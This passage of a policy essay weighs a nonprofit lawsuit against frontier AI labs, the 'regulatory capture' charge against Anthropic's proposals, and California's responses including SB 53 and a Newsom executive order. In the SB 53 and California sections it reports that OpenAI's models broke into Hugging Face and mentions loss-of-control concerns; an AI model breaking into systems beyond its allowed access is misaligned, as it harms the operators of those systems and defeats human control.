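### A lawsuit as an accusation

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits want the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

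A lawsuit fits the view that AI companies are reckless, because it needs defendants who did something wrong. The company leaders' warnings are evidence that they knew of the danger. Competitive pressure would not be much of a defense, because a company usually can't excuse an unfair practice by showing that its rivals do the same.

But the nonprofits want to do more than assign blame. Fines or damages would punish the companies for past conduct, while an order to stop all five would also end most of the American race at once. The order would not stop Chinese labs or a new American company that the nonprofits had not sued.

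The case faces serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the main Californian statute have had to show that they lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy, so a nonprofit may be able to count its spending on AI risk as a loss. One test that California's courts use for unfairness weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. A judge would have to apply that test to all of frontier AI, while experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

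### "Regulatory capture"

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term comes from economists such as George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In June, Axios had predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules "to lock in its own dominance".

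Rules can do this because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, the large lab in the example would pay 0.05% of its revenue and the small firm 25%. The large lab might welcome the rules if they kept the small firm out of the market.

Thresholds are the usual way to keep regulation from falling on small companies. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and their law imposes no costs on small firms. McCandlish added that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Amodei's compulsory wait would also set back the leading company the most, because it has the strongest models to use in its research.

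The history of SB 53 also doesn't fit well with the charge that big companies want tough rules to keep rivals out, because industry lobbying made the bill weaker. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed the law and only asked California to strengthen it after its own models had broken into Hugging Face. That request could show concern about safety or a wish to burden its rivals too, but it is also what one would expect from a company that feels trapped in a race.

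Sacks's charge is stronger when applied to who writes and enforces the rules. Companies know far more about frontier models than officials do, so they can propose tests that they already pass. A draft bill that overrides state laws and doesn't require evaluators to be licensed would give companies more chances to influence how they are supervised. Amodei wants safeguards against political favoritism, but these would restrain officials who abuse their power to block models and wouldn't restrain companies that gain influence over those officials.

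### Opposite targets from one diagnosis

The difficulty diagnosis has led to both the widest and the narrowest proposals discussed here. MIRI would have governments monitor chips, including those at universities, while the Trump administration, which accepts a mild form of the diagnosis, recommends research. They disagree about how likely and how near a catastrophe is, and about how much freedom is worth giving up to avoid one, rather than about its cause.

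People also draw different conclusions about the law from competitive pressure. Amodei concludes that Congress should set binding rules for the American labs, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concludes from a race with China that nobody should slow them down. Among people who blame reckless companies, some want regulators to supervise those companies closely, while others fear that the companies would end up controlling the regulators.

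California now shows the mismatch most clearly. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that after the break-ins, Newsom issued an executive order reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the resulting recommendations. In his statement, Newsom blames the federal government for letting companies regulate themselves, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", which treats the companies as untrustworthy. Yet the recommended standards would apply to all AI companies, including those that have done nothing wrong. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

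Someone worried about competitive pressure would want such a cap, although the recommendations justify it by the danger of losing control. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. The governments where the other 18 are based would have to decide whether to impose their own caps.
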